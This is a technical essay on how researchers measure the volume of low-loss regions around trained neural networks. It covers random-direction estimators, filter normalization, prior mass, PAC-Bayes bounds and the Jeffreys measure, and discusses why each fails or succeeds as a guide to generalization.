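32-bit numbers are arguably so finely spaced that the grid hardly affects training, which would remove the reason for counting grid points. The formats that compress large language models after training have coarse grids, but many of them use yet another spacing. In these formats, a block of 16 or 32 weights shares a scale. With an integer grid, the values within a block are evenly spaced, but the step size differs between blocks and usually depends on the largest weight in each.

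### Measuring radii in random directions

The remaining argument is empirical. If the regions around good and bad solutions differ enormously in volume, distortions from the coordinates might not matter. The standard evidence comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, who estimated volumes by walking away from a trained network in random directions. Let $r(\phi)$ be the distance in direction $\phi$ at which the loss first reaches the threshold. In two dimensions, a thin wedge of the region has the same area as a wedge of a circle with radius $r(\phi)$, so the total area is the average of $\pi r^2$ over all directions. In $n$ dimensions the volume is

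$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_\phi\!\left[r(\phi)^n\right],$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 and 3,000 random directions.

The bad solutions used for comparison came from "poisoned" training, which added a second set of examples and a penalty for giving them their correct labels. A large enough network can fit the training set while mislabeling the added examples, and the weight on the penalty controls how badly it generalizes. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2%. The regions around the good solutions had at least $10^{10,000}$ times the volume of those around the bad ones.

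The size of that gap is hard to judge in a space with so many dimensions. If the network had about 270,000 weights, like the one of the same type that Huang and colleagues trained on another image dataset, the gap would correspond to a region only 9% wider in every direction. A 9% difference in the scale of the weights could produce or hide the gap. Huang and colleagues were aware of the problem. They corrected their plots of the loss for weight scale and ended by asking how to define volume correctly in a space with such symmetries.

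The estimator has a separate weakness. In a high-dimensional ellipsoid with semi-axes $R_i$, nearly every random direction has about the same radius, given by

$$\frac{1}{r^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{R_i^2},$$

as Scherlis and Belrose show. The true volume depends on the product of the $R_i$. Take 1,000 dimensions, half with a semi-axis of 1 and half with a semi-axis of 10. A ball of equal volume would have a radius of 3.16, but a typical sampled radius is 1.4, and even the largest of 500 samples would be only about 1.5. The estimate therefore falls short by more than 300 orders of magnitude. It would also put this ellipsoid far below a ball of radius 2, which in fact has about $10^{199}$ times less volume.

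More samples don't help much, because the directions that dominate the average are too rare to appear in the sample. Since $1/R_i^2$ is proportional to curvature, the typical radius reflects average curvature, which is the trace of the Hessian divided by $n$. *Hessian and Basin volume*, an online primer, also criticizes random sampling for tracking something close to the trace in practice, even though the volume depends on the determinant.

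### Volume and the amount of training data

Poisoned networks are an easy test because nobody would expect ordinary training to produce them. Fan and colleagues used the same estimator for a more natural comparison. They trained one network on a small dataset and others on larger datasets that included it, then measured the region around each network using only the loss on the small dataset. All the networks fit the small dataset, but those trained on more data generalized better.

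Each estimate used 500 random directions and 50,000 passes over the dataset. The main tasks used handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photographs (CIFAR-10), points arranged in a spiral (the "swiss roll"), and arithmetic modulo 97. The experiments were repeated with different random initializations and samples of the data. Cutting the number of directions to 50 lowered the estimates, but the trends remained.

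They first confirmed the poisoning result with a simpler recipe that only adds mislabeled images. The regions were noticeably smaller even when these images amounted to about 3% of the original training set. The exceptions were a few CIFAR-10 runs with little poisoning.

Extra data with correct labels also made the regions smaller, but this time the smaller regions generalized better. With the loss computed on 60 digits, networks trained on only those 60 occupied much larger regions than networks trained on all 60,000. The networks trained on 60 digits had a test accuracy of about 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for those trained on all 60,000. Fan and colleagues conclude that training favors large regions, but the best solutions can lie in small ones. More data helps because it shrinks the large, poor regions faster than the small, good ones, until a good region is the largest.

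Within a single dataset, the usual association between larger regions and better test accuracy mostly reappeared. Smaller batches increased both, as did sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep the highest loss in its neighborhood low. Among 50 networks that differed only in their initialization, the relationship was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data. A larger region therefore seems useful as a sign of better test accuracy among networks trained on the same examples, but misleading when one network has learned from many more.

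They also found a power law for the image tasks. When they trained on $D$ examples and measured the region with the loss on those same examples, the largest radius was roughly proportional to $D^\alpha$ over three orders of magnitude, with $\alpha$ negative. The estimate of $V$ grows roughly as the $n$th power of that radius, so even a small $\alpha$ changes it greatly. For the main MNIST network, which has 235,146 parameters, ten times as much data lowers the estimated volume by about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

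| Network and data | Change from the standard setup | Exponent $\alpha$ | Radius after tenfold data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | None | −0.18 | 66% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Loss threshold of 0.01 | −0.26 | 54% |
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD instead of AdamW | −0.14 | 72% |
| MNIST, fully connected | No filter normalization | −0.09 | 82% |
| MNIST, convolutional | None | −0.09 | 82% |
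| CIFAR-10, fully connected | None | −0.34 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | None | −0.23 | 58% |

The exponent depends heavily on the threshold and the way volume is measured, so the task alone does not determine it. But Fan and colleagues note that architectures and training methods that do better with little data tend to have exponents closer to zero.

The swiss roll and modular arithmetic did not follow the pattern. With enough data, the networks found by training sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on larger datasets, and there was no power law. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many small regions of the same kind, with a large total volume. They also point out that the differences were no bigger than those between random initializations. The suggestion is reasonable, but it means that one cannot refute the volume hypothesis from the volume of one region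 without also knowing how many similar regions there are.

Modular arithmetic also gave the clearest example of volume not tracking generalization over time. Trained on about a third of the data, the network soon fit those examples but failed on the rest. Training ten times as long hardly changed the training loss but greatly increased test accuracy, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The volume fell steadily throughout, including the long period when test accuracy stayed flat.

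### Infinite volume and local regions

Dinh and colleagues proved that low-loss regions in ReLU networks have infinite volume, so researchers usually measure the plain volume of a smaller region. Fan and colleagues defend using the star-shaped region by arguing that test loss can vary greatly across the whole low-loss region, so a local measurement may be more informative than a global one.

But in their experiments with little data, the star-shaped region is infinite too, because a small dataset leaves many first-layer directions free. With 60 images, their MNIST network has at least 185,344 such directions out of 235,146, and so does every other network in the comparison. The finite numbers they report therefore cannot be the volumes of these regions. They are better understood as a measure of how much random noise a network tolerates. That property is still meaningful, and the networks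 clearly differed in it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random steps from the networks trained on little data went farther than any from the networks trained on the full set.

Another answer is to bound the weights with a box or a penalty on their size, but the volumes then depend on the bound. This dependence matters little for the free directions in the first layer. Those directions depend only on the training images, so they are the same for every network, and a large box multiplies all the volumes by nearly the same factor. The directions along which layers rescale differ from network to network, so bounding them can affect how the networks' volumes compare.

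### Filter normalization

Ordinary training can produce misleading differences in weight scale. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 examples. The small-batch solution looked much wider without weight decay, but the large-batch solution looked wider with it, even though small batches still gave the better test error. Small batches mean more steps per pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often, and smaller weights look more sensitive to a step of fixed length. The size of the weights didn't affect what the classifier computed, because it used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard variance.

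Their remedy was filter normalization. A filter is the set of weights going into one unit. If $d_j$ is the part of a random direction that belongs to filter $j$, and $w_j$ is the filter itself, the method replaces

$$d_j \;\leftarrow\; \frac{d_j}{\|d_j\|}\,\|w_j\|.$$

A step of a given length then changes every filter by the same fraction of its size. With this correction the differences between the two solutions became much subtler, and the wider-looking one now had the lower test error. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* also reports that normalizing by filter gave a better correlation with test error than normalizing by layer, so part of the case for the method is the same correlation it is used to show. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) lists four such schemes, which normalize by weight, filter, layer or whole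 model, and finds that none stops layer outputs from changing uncontrollably in some networks.

Fan and colleagues use a slightly different version in most of their experiments, multiplying a random number for each weight by the norm of the filter or layer that contains the weight. They explain that multiplying by the weight itself would fail because a weight of zero would never move, so the radius in that direction would be infinite. They do not describe any correction for the change in volume caused by scaling with the norm.

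Write $F_i(w^*)$ for the norm that multiplies the step in weight $i$ when the trained network is $w^*$. Recording distances in units of the unscaled random vector amounts to using the coordinates $w_i / F_i(w^*)$, so the result is an estimate of

$$V_F(w^*) = \frac{V_{\text{star}}(w^*)}{\prod_i F_i(w^*)}.$$

Rescaling whole layers leaves this ratio unchanged, but rescaling a single unit can change it. Suppose we double the 784 weights into one hidden unit of the 784-100-10 network and halve the 10 weights out of it. Each halved weight belongs to a different output filter, along with 99 unchanged weights, so the filter norms do not compensate exactly. If the weights in each output filter are equally large, $V_F$ falls by a factor of about 24. Plain volume changes far more, by a factor of $10^{233}$.

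The lack of a common unit matters even within a single region. Suppose two networks lie in the same low-loss region, and a straight line from either one to any point in the region stays inside it. The region has one Lebesgue volume. But if the second network's norms are 10% larger, then in a network the size of Fan and colleagues' MNIST model, the region measures about $10^{9,733}$ times smaller from the second network than from the first. Comparing the two under one measure requires multiplying each result by its own $\prod_i F_i$, which brings back plain volume and its dependence on layer scale. Scherlis and Belrose also stretch their random directions, but they divide by a factor that exactly offsets the stretching, so they still estimate volume in the original weights.

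Measurements in different units also cannot be added together. This weakens the explanation of the swiss roll results as many small regions with a large total volume, because computing that total requires a single measure. The units also cannot be justified as the coordinates of training, because neither gradient descent nor its noise uses units taken from the network that training eventually reaches.

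Fan and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiment without filter normalization. The results varied more but showed the same trends, so plain volume ranks the networks in the same order on that task. The power-law exponent, however, changed from −0.18 to −0.09. If both estimates tracked true volumes, this difference would mean that weight norms grow with the amount of data, roughly doubling when the data increase a thousandfold. About half of the shrinkage measured with filter normalization would then come from growth in the weight norms it uses as units.

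There is a way to keep both a single measure and the agreement between rescaled layers, which is to let the density at each point depend on the norms at that point:

$$p(w) = \prod_i \frac{1}{F_i(w)}.$$

Filter-normalized volume approximates the size of the star-shaped region under this measure if the norms barely change across it. Like the floating-point count, this measure treats scale logarithmically, but for whole filters instead of single weights. The full low-loss region still has infinite volume under it, by the same argument Dinh and colleagues use for layers of equal size.

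## Weighting volume by a prior over weights

The size of a region $R$ of weight space can be measured by its prior mass $P(R)$, the probability that a draw from a specified prior lands in $R$. This mass is always finite because the prior's total over weight space is 1. A density that only evens out the scales of layers still gives every low-loss region of a ReLU network infinite volume.

For example, the weights attached to a blank pixel can take any value, which makes the Lebesgue volume infinite. If the prior draws each weight independently, each of these weights has probability 1 of taking an allowed value. They therefore multiply the prior mass by 1 and don't affect comparisons between basins.

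### Changing coordinates with and without the prior

Prior mass, like any probability, stays the same under a change of coordinates if the density changes with them. For example, if a single weight $w$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interval from 0 to 0.1 has mass 0.040 and the interval from 1 to 1.1 has mass 0.023. In the coordinate $\psi = w^3$, the intervals run from 0 to 0.001 and from 1 to 1.331, so the second is 331 times as long as the first. The masses are still 0.040 and 0.023 because the transformed density has a tall spike at zero.

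The transformed density is no longer a bell curve. Someone who has only seen $\psi$ might reasonably put a normal prior on it, again with a standard deviation of 1. The first interval then has mass 0.0004 and the second 0.067, which reverses the comparison. The reversal comes from using a different prior, not from the change of coordinates. A prior that is Gaussian in one coordinate need not be Gaussian in another.

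KL divergence also stays the same if both distributions change with the coordinates, and *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) uses this to derive a bound on test error that does not change under ReLU rescaling. Smith and Le had made a similar argument in reply to Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling the weights changes the curvatures $\lambda_i$, but keeping the same model means rescaling the weight decay $\lambda$ too, and the evidence depends only on the ratios $\lambda_i/\lambda$. They add in a footnote that the usual curvature-based approximation to the evidence is not invariant under other reparameterizations.

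### Prior mass as a description length

Scherlis and Belrose apply Hinton and van Camp's code to a whole region. If every network in $R$ is equally acceptable, the sender can pick one from a uniform distribution on $R$. Its density is $1/\mathrm{vol}(R)$, so the average net length of the message is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Unif}(R)\,\|\,P) = -\log \mathrm{vol}(R) - \mathbb{E}_{w\in R}[\log p(w)].$$

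For a normal prior that gives each of $n$ weights a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, this becomes

$$n\log(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) \;+\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\in R}\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; \log\mathrm{vol}(R).$$

The first term is the same for every region. The rest depends on the region's volume and on its mean squared distance from the origin, measured in units of the prior's standard deviation. If the prior's standard deviation differs between layers, we divide each weight by its layer's standard deviation before squaring.

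Scaling up a region changes the two terms in opposite directions. If the mean squared weight in the region is $\sigma^2$ and every weight is multiplied by 1.1, the greater volume adds $0.095n$ nats to the log of the weighted volume and the greater distance from the origin subtracts $0.105n$, so the changes nearly cancel. If every weight is doubled, the volume term adds $0.69n$ and the distance term subtracts $1.5n$.

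The prior restricted to $R$ has density $p(w)/P(R)$. Its divergence from $P$ is exactly $-\log P(R)$, the lowest of any distribution on $R$. The negative log of prior mass is therefore itself a description length, and Scherlis and Belrose's expression, which uses a uniform distribution, is an upper bound on it. The two are equal when the prior density is constant across $R$. If $R$ has infinite volume, no uniform distribution on it exists, but the restricted prior is still defined.

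A family of theorems called PAC-Bayes bounds also links the divergence from a prior to test error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard version, in which the prior $P$ is fixed before seeing the data and training chooses a distribution $Q$ over weights. With high probability, the average test loss of networks drawn from $Q$ exceeds their average training loss by at most an amount that grows with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. Any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound, though a badly chosen one gives a loose bound. Lebesgue volume on an unbounded weight space cannot serve as $P$ because it is not a probability distribution.

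### Evidence and the Occam factor

Prior mass is also what the Occam factor measures. For a model with $k$ parameters and a roughly Gaussian posterior, MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), wrote the evidence as

$$p(D) \approx p(D\,|\,w^*)\;\times\; p(w^*)\,(2\pi)^{k/2}(\det A)^{-1/2},$$

where $w^*$ is the most probable setting and $A$ is the Hessian of the negative log posterior there. The second factor is a prior density times the effective volume of the posterior peak, and so approximately the prior mass of the weights that the data leave plausible. If the prior is uniform, one can think of the model as a collection of equally likely submodels, only one of which survives the data. An Occam factor of 1/100 means that there were 100 of them.

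MacKay also noted that relabeling parameters produces identical peaks, and that the formula must be multiplied by the number of these peaks. The 100 hidden units of the 784-100-10 network can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways, so the region around one trained network is one of at least that many copies.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov et al., 2022) shows how much leaving out the copies can matter. In its example, the data depend on a single parameter $w$ only through $\sin w$, and the prior is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. A wider prior gives each peak less mass but includes more copies of the peak, so the evidence stays roughly constant. An estimate based on one peak falls as the prior widens, which makes a wide prior look worse than it is.

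They also dispute that the evidence, even when computed exactly, is a good guide to generalization, despite the correlation MacKay found. They argue that the evidence is the probability that a model's prior generates the training data, whereas generalization depends on what the model predicts after learning from that data. A spread-out prior gives any particular dataset a low probability, but a few examples may be enough to narrow it to good solutions. They found cases among trained neural network architectures in which higher evidence went with worse generalization.

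This objection is about comparing models with different priors. Two regions of one weight space share a prior, and if their training losses are equal, Bayes' rule weights them by prior mass. But the ratio of those masses can depend heavily on the width of the prior.

### The width of the prior

In log-odds, the neighborhood of the coin with a 1% chance of heads is five times as long as the fair coin's. A normal prior on the log-odds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, reverses the order. The biased coin has log-odds of about −4.6, where the prior density is about 38,000 times lower than at 0. After accounting for the length of the biased coin's neighborhood and the change in density across it, the fair coin's neighborhood has roughly 7,000 times the prior mass.

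With a standard deviation of 5, the density at the biased coin is only 1.5 times lower. The extra length outweighs this, so the biased coin's neighborhood has 3.3 times the mass of the fair coin's. The two masses are equal at a standard deviation of about 2.6. For 1,000 independent coins, all fair or all biased, the narrower prior gives the fair coins' neighborhood more than $10^{3,800}$ times the mass of the biased coins', while the wider prior gives the biased coins' neighborhood about $10^{518}$ times the mass of the fair coins'.

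Both priors are defensible. Under the narrow prior, 95% of coins have a probability of heads between 12% and 88%. Under the wide prior, about 36% of coins land on the same side more than 99% of the time, which would suit someone who expects most outcomes to be nearly certain.

In the description-length formula, $\sigma$ determines how much a region's distance from the origin counts relative to its volume. Consider two regions in a space of 100,000 weights. The mean squared weight in the first is $\sigma^2$. The second is 1% wider in every direction, but its mean squared weight is 3% larger. The second region's extra volume shortens its description by 995 nats, but its extra distance lengthens it by 1,500, so the first region has the shorter description by about 500 nats. With a prior 1.5 times as wide, the extra distance adds only 667 nats, and the second region has the shorter description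 by about 330. A very wide prior ranks regions by their Lebesgue volume, and a very narrow one ranks them by their closeness to the origin.

One response is to choose $\sigma$ by maximizing the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. Suppose the weights that generalize best are large, while some smaller weights fit the data moderately well. A prior wide enough to include the best weights also puts mass on many settings that fit badly, so the evidence may be higher for a narrow prior that nearly excludes the best weights. They expect the problem to disappear with enough data.

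### Rescaled copies of one ReLU network

A Gaussian prior gives every region finite mass, but rescaled copies of a network can still have different masses. Rouchouse and colleagues use a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$. They place a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ on each weight, and compare it with a normal distribution $Q$ that centers each weight on its trained value, with a standard deviation equal to that value's size. Multiplying $w_1$ by $a$ and dividing $w_2$ by $a$ leaves the distribution of functions unchanged, but the divergence of $Q$ from the prior grows like $a^2w_1^2/\sigma^2$ as $a$ increases. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\sigma$ are all 1, the divergence is $a^2 + a^{-2} - 1$ nats, which is 1 at $a = 1$ and about 99 at $a = 10$. The area that $Q$ covers stays the same, because one weight's spread grows as the other's shrinks, so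 the whole increase comes from $Q$'s greater distance from the prior's center.

In larger networks, volume and distance both change. The description length of a region becomes, after rescaling,

$$\mathrm{KL} - (n_1-n_2)\log a + \frac{(a^2-1)\,\mathbb{E}\|W_1\|^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(a^{-2}-1)\,\mathbb{E}\|W_2\|^2}{2\sigma_2^2}.$$

Suppose that in the 784-100-10 network the mean squared weight in each layer equals that layer's prior variance. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's makes the region's volume $10^{23,300}$ times larger, as before. But its description becomes about 63,600 nats longer, so its prior probability is $10^{27,600}$ times smaller. Halving the first layer's weights and doubling the second's also lengthens the description, by about 25,700 nats. The original region has a shorter description than any copy made by rescaling whole layers in this way.

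Rescaling is a symmetry, not a reparameterization, so we can't remove the difference by transforming the prior along with the weights. A random draw from the prior is more likely to land near one copy than near the other. The figures are correct probabilities of drawing those regions, but they are not properties of the function.

Rouchouse and colleagues search for the rescaling with the smallest divergence. This is legitimate in a generalization bound because $Q$ and its rescaled version produce the same functions with the same probabilities. Their algorithm finds the best fixed rescaling of the hidden units. On fully connected networks for handwritten digits and a convolutional network for color photographs, it typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, and it made some uninformative bounds informative. A more thorough remedy is to add up the prior mass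 of all the weights that compute the same function.

### Estimating the prior mass of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate prior mass for real networks. Around each trained network, or "anchor", they take the star-shaped region where the cost stays below a threshold. The cost can be the loss, but they mostly use the average KL divergence between the anchor's predictions and the perturbed network's, with a threshold of 0.01 nats. Computing this divergence requires inputs but no labels, and it is zero at the anchor even if training has not reached a minimum.

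It also makes the region stricter than a low-loss region, because it excludes networks that fit the data equally well but make different predictions. They argue that such regions are still a good proxy for low-loss ones, because the Hessian of the divergence is the Fisher information, which is closely related to the Hessian of the loss.

Some of these regions had infinite Lebesgue volume, for example because several pixels were always blank in the dataset they used to test a small digit classifier. They therefore replaced Lebesgue volume with a Gaussian based on the distribution used for initialization. The estimator still picks random directions $u$ and finds the distance $r(u)$ at which the cost reaches the threshold, but now it integrates the prior density along the way:

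$$P(R) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\int_0^{r(u)} p(w^* + ru)\,r^{n-1}\,dr\right].$$

The factor $r^{n-1}$ accounts for the widening of a cone with distance from the anchor. The integral stays finite even when $r(u)$ is infinite. To help reach flat directions that uniform sampling misses, the method stretches the random directions using statistics that the Adam optimizer has already collected about each weight's gradients.

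For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from the initialization distribution would land in the region with probability

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^8}}.$$

That is a one followed by 360 million zeros. They compare it to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

If the cost function is quadratic, the radius in every direction grows as the square root of the threshold $\epsilon$, so the volume grows as $\epsilon^{n/2}$. The estimates for Pythia followed this closely, with a slope of about $n/2$ for log probability against log threshold. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore makes the probability smaller by about another 15 million orders of magnitude. A ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights showed similar scaling for thresholds between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$. Other researchers have measured smaller exponents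 using the training loss, and Scherlis and Belrose suspect that either their use of KL divergence or their Gaussian prior explains the difference.

They also trained a poisoned ConvNeXt network, using the method of Huang and colleagues. It ended with a smaller prior mass than the normally trained network, both on held-out images and on the clean part of the training data. For much of training its mass was larger, and it fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison sets diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose attribute this to poisoning first slowing learning and later forcing the network to learn something more complicated. In Pythia, the mass fell rapidly at the start of training and more smoothly afterward.

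They acknowledge that they don't know how accurate the estimates are. The chance of overestimating the mass by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most 1 in $10^m$, so each estimate is a reliable lower bound. But without the stretching, an estimate is very likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too low, and nobody knows how much of that gap the stretching closes. They were surprised that using the full Hessian to choose the stretching barely helped with the digit classifier, while using only its diagonal helped a lot.

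Another reason for caution is that the Pythia figure corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to send each weight as an ordinary floating-point number. Either the estimate is far below the true mass, or the initialization distribution is a very inefficient code for trained weights, or both.

Comparing two lower bounds is also less reliable than comparing the masses themselves, because the method might underestimate one region more than the other. The poisoned network had the smaller estimate both with and without the stretching, which gives the ordering some support. Even if the ordering is right, a smaller mass can come from a narrower region, larger weights, or both, and a single total does not separate them.

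A follow-up post from EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, reported less encouraging results. It examined networks with one to five additional layers, five activation functions and a range of weight scales. Mass did not show the expected decrease with depth and weight scale, both of which should make the functions more complex. In networks trained on modular addition, the mass generally fell during training but did not predict how well they learned. Networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother activation function, had similar masses, but more of the GELU networks generalized after first memorizing the data.

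### Whether initialization fixes the prior

A defender of prior mass can answer the coin example by saying that nobody has to choose a width, because a training program already draws its starting weights from a definite distribution. If that distribution is the prior, a region's mass is the probability that training starts inside it. This mass also doesn't depend on the coordinates, since a program that stores the weights in another form but starts from the same random networks has the same prior.

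The initialization distribution can be awkward to use as the prior. The networks in EleutherAI's post were initialized from a uniform distribution over a limited range, the PyTorch default, but the post measured their regions with a Gaussian. Under the uniform distribution, a region has zero mass if even one weight has moved outside the range by more than the region's width. A Gaussian gives such a region nonzero mass, but that mass depends on the Gaussian's tails, which the uniform distribution lacks.

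Training can also involve a second distribution that could serve as the prior. Smith and Le, for instance, derive their prior from weight decay. A run that uses weight decay also has an initialization distribution, and its width can differ from that of the weight-decay prior.

The more serious objection is that trained weights may lie far from typical initial ones. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) followed 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million weights, and found that their norm grew roughly as the square root of the number of training steps. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) reports growth from initialization to the end of training in five larger models of the Pythia family, although the attention output weights in the smallest of them fell 46% from their peak. In *OPEN-1B*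 (2026), a fully documented language-model run, however, the norms of the query and key weights leveled off after 120 to 180 billion tokens, when weight decay began to dominate the effect of the gradients.

When a network has many weights, even a modest increase in their norm takes it outside the range of plausible draws from the prior. Nearly all draws from a normal prior on $n$ weights have a norm close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. With 31 million weights, the prior probability of a norm at least 10% larger than this is about $10^{-130,000}$, and the probability of one at least twice as large is about $10^{-11,000,000}$. If training increases the norm this much, every trained network lies in the far tail of the prior, and the comparison between two of them depends heavily on how far out each one is.

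Training also changes the shape of the weight distribution. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, trained many small networks on handwritten digits. A Gaussian with independent weights fit the networks' weights well at initialization but poorly after training, when a good fit required allowing correlations between weights. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found that trained fully connected networks have more very large weights than a Gaussian would predict, and that neighboring weights in convolutional filters are correlated.

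The objection is weaker for extremely wide networks. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes the "lazy" regime, in which individual weights stay closer to their initial values as the width increases. But networks in this regime do not seem to learn new internal features, so many researchers doubt that it is a good model of networks used in practice.

Centering the prior on the trained network removes the penalty for distance, but then each network has its own measure, as with filter normalization. Fitting one prior to many trained networks gives them all the same measure. But if those networks learned from the same training data, the prior depends on that data, and the standard PAC-Bayes guarantee no longer applies.

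A prior can be fitted to some of the data and then used for the rest. Lotfi and colleagues do this with their conditional marginal likelihood, which uses the posterior after the first $m-1$ examples as the prior for the remaining ones. It agreed better with generalization than the ordinary marginal likelihood did. The mass of a region under such a prior depends on which examples come first and how many of them are used, and it is no longer the probability that a network drawn at random, without using any data, falls in that region.

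## Fisher and Jeffreys volume: counting distinguishable models

A prior taken from the initialization distribution depends on how somebody chose to start training. In 1946 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed deriving the measure from the model's own predictions instead. The Jeffreys measure has density

$$\sqrt{\det F(w)},$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The density is high where a small change in the parameters changes the predicted distribution a lot. If the measure has a finite total, dividing by that total gives a probability distribution, the Jeffreys prior. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, credit Jeffreys's book with the general principle of using Fisher information to derive a prior for someone with no other knowledge of the parameters.

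For a coin with heads probability $p$, the density is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a fair coin and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. Dividing by its integral, $\pi$, gives the Jeffreys prior, which assigns 6.4% probability to $p < 0.01$, compared with 1% under a uniform prior on $p$.

### Invariance

Let $\psi = \varphi(w)$ be new coordinates, with Jacobian $J$. By the chain rule, $F_\psi = J^{-\top}F_w J^{-1}$, and a small volume $dw$ becomes $d\psi = |\det J|\,dw$. Therefore

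$$\sqrt{\det F_\psi}\;d\psi = \frac{\sqrt{\det F_w}}{|\det J|}\,|\det J|\,dw = \sqrt{\det F_w}\;dw.$$

Ordinary priors also keep their masses under a change of coordinates if we transform their densities to match. But the Jeffreys rule gives the same measure in whichever coordinates we apply it. *A Metropolis-Adjusted Langevin Algorithm for Sampling Jeffreys Prior* (2025) calls it a canonical choice for this reason.

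Invariance alone does not justify choosing the Jeffreys measure. Balasubramanian, in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions* (1996), notes that many other rules are also invariant, and that Jeffreys also considered priors based on other distances between distributions. For example, if two coins have probabilities $p$ and $q$ of landing heads, we could measure the distance between them by adding up the absolute differences between their outcome probabilities. That distance is $2|p-q|$ in any coordinates, so a measure built from it is invariant, but it is uniform in $p$, unlike the Jeffreys measure.

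### Counting distinguishable distributions

Balasubramanian starts from the idea that someone with no information should treat all distributions, rather than all parameter values, as equally likely. Nearby parameters give nearly identical distributions, so the first step is to decide when two distributions count as different.

Suppose we see $N$ independent observations and have to guess whether they came from distribution $P$ or distribution $Q$. We allow a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of answering $Q$ when the truth is $P$. Let $\beta_N$ be the lowest achievable probability of the opposite error. Stein's lemma, a standard result on hypothesis testing, is that

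$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\ln\beta_N = -\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

so the error falls roughly as $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The divergence of a fair coin from one with $p = 0.51$ is 0.0002 nats. The divergence of a coin with $p = 0.01$ from one with $p = 0.02$ is 0.0031 nats. Both pairs are one percentage point apart, but the second takes about a sixteenth as many throws to tell apart.

Next, choose an error level $\beta^*$ that is too high for a useful test. The distributions that are hard to distinguish from $P$ are roughly those with

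$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \le \frac{\kappa}{N}, \qquad \kappa = \ln(1-\epsilon) - \ln\beta^*.$$

With many observations this region is small, and the divergence within it is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in parameters. The region is therefore an ellipsoid. In $d$ dimensions its volume is

$$V_N = \frac{(2\pi\kappa/N)^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det F}}.$$

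Balasubramanian calls this the volume of indistinguishability. It is small where the predictions change quickly.

The last step is to cover the parameter space with as few of these cells as possible and give each cell the same weight. Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, illustrates this with a space divided into regions where the Fisher information is constant. A region with volume $U_i$ needs about $U_i/V_i$ cells, so its share of the total is

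$$\frac{U_i/V_i}{\sum_j U_j/V_j} = \frac{U_i\sqrt{\det F_i}}{\sum_j U_j\sqrt{\det F_j}}.$$

The error levels and the number of observations cancel. Ellipsoids cannot tile a space, so the cells overlap, but the overlap is equally dense everywhere and cancels too. As $N$ goes to infinity, the cells shrink to points, and the same formula holds for Fisher information that varies continuously. The limiting density is $\sqrt{\det F}$ divided by its integral over the parameter space.

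For the coin, 10,000 throws multiply Fisher lengths by 100, so the range from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$ has a length of $100\pi$ and contains about 314 distinguishable coins. Neighboring coins differ in $p$ by about 0.005 near $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 near $p = 0.01$.

Balasubramanian calls the argument a "construction" rather than a "derivation" because it assumes that every cell should have equal weight. The argument also takes the limit of unlimited data and assumes that the Fisher matrix is nonsingular everywhere. Both assumptions cause problems in neural networks.

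### The Jeffreys volume of a basin

The construction has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to compare basins. Take all the parameters whose predictions differ from those of $w^*$ by a KL divergence of at most $\eta$. To leading order this neighborhood has Lebesgue volume $\omega_d(2\eta)^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det F}$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of a unit ball. Multiplying by the Jeffreys density gives

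$$V_{\text{Jeffreys}} = \omega_d\,(2\eta)^{d/2},$$

which is the same at every $w^*$. The two coin neighborhoods used earlier confirm this: both have a Jeffreys volume of about 0.028. The two 1,000-coin models also have equal Jeffreys volumes.

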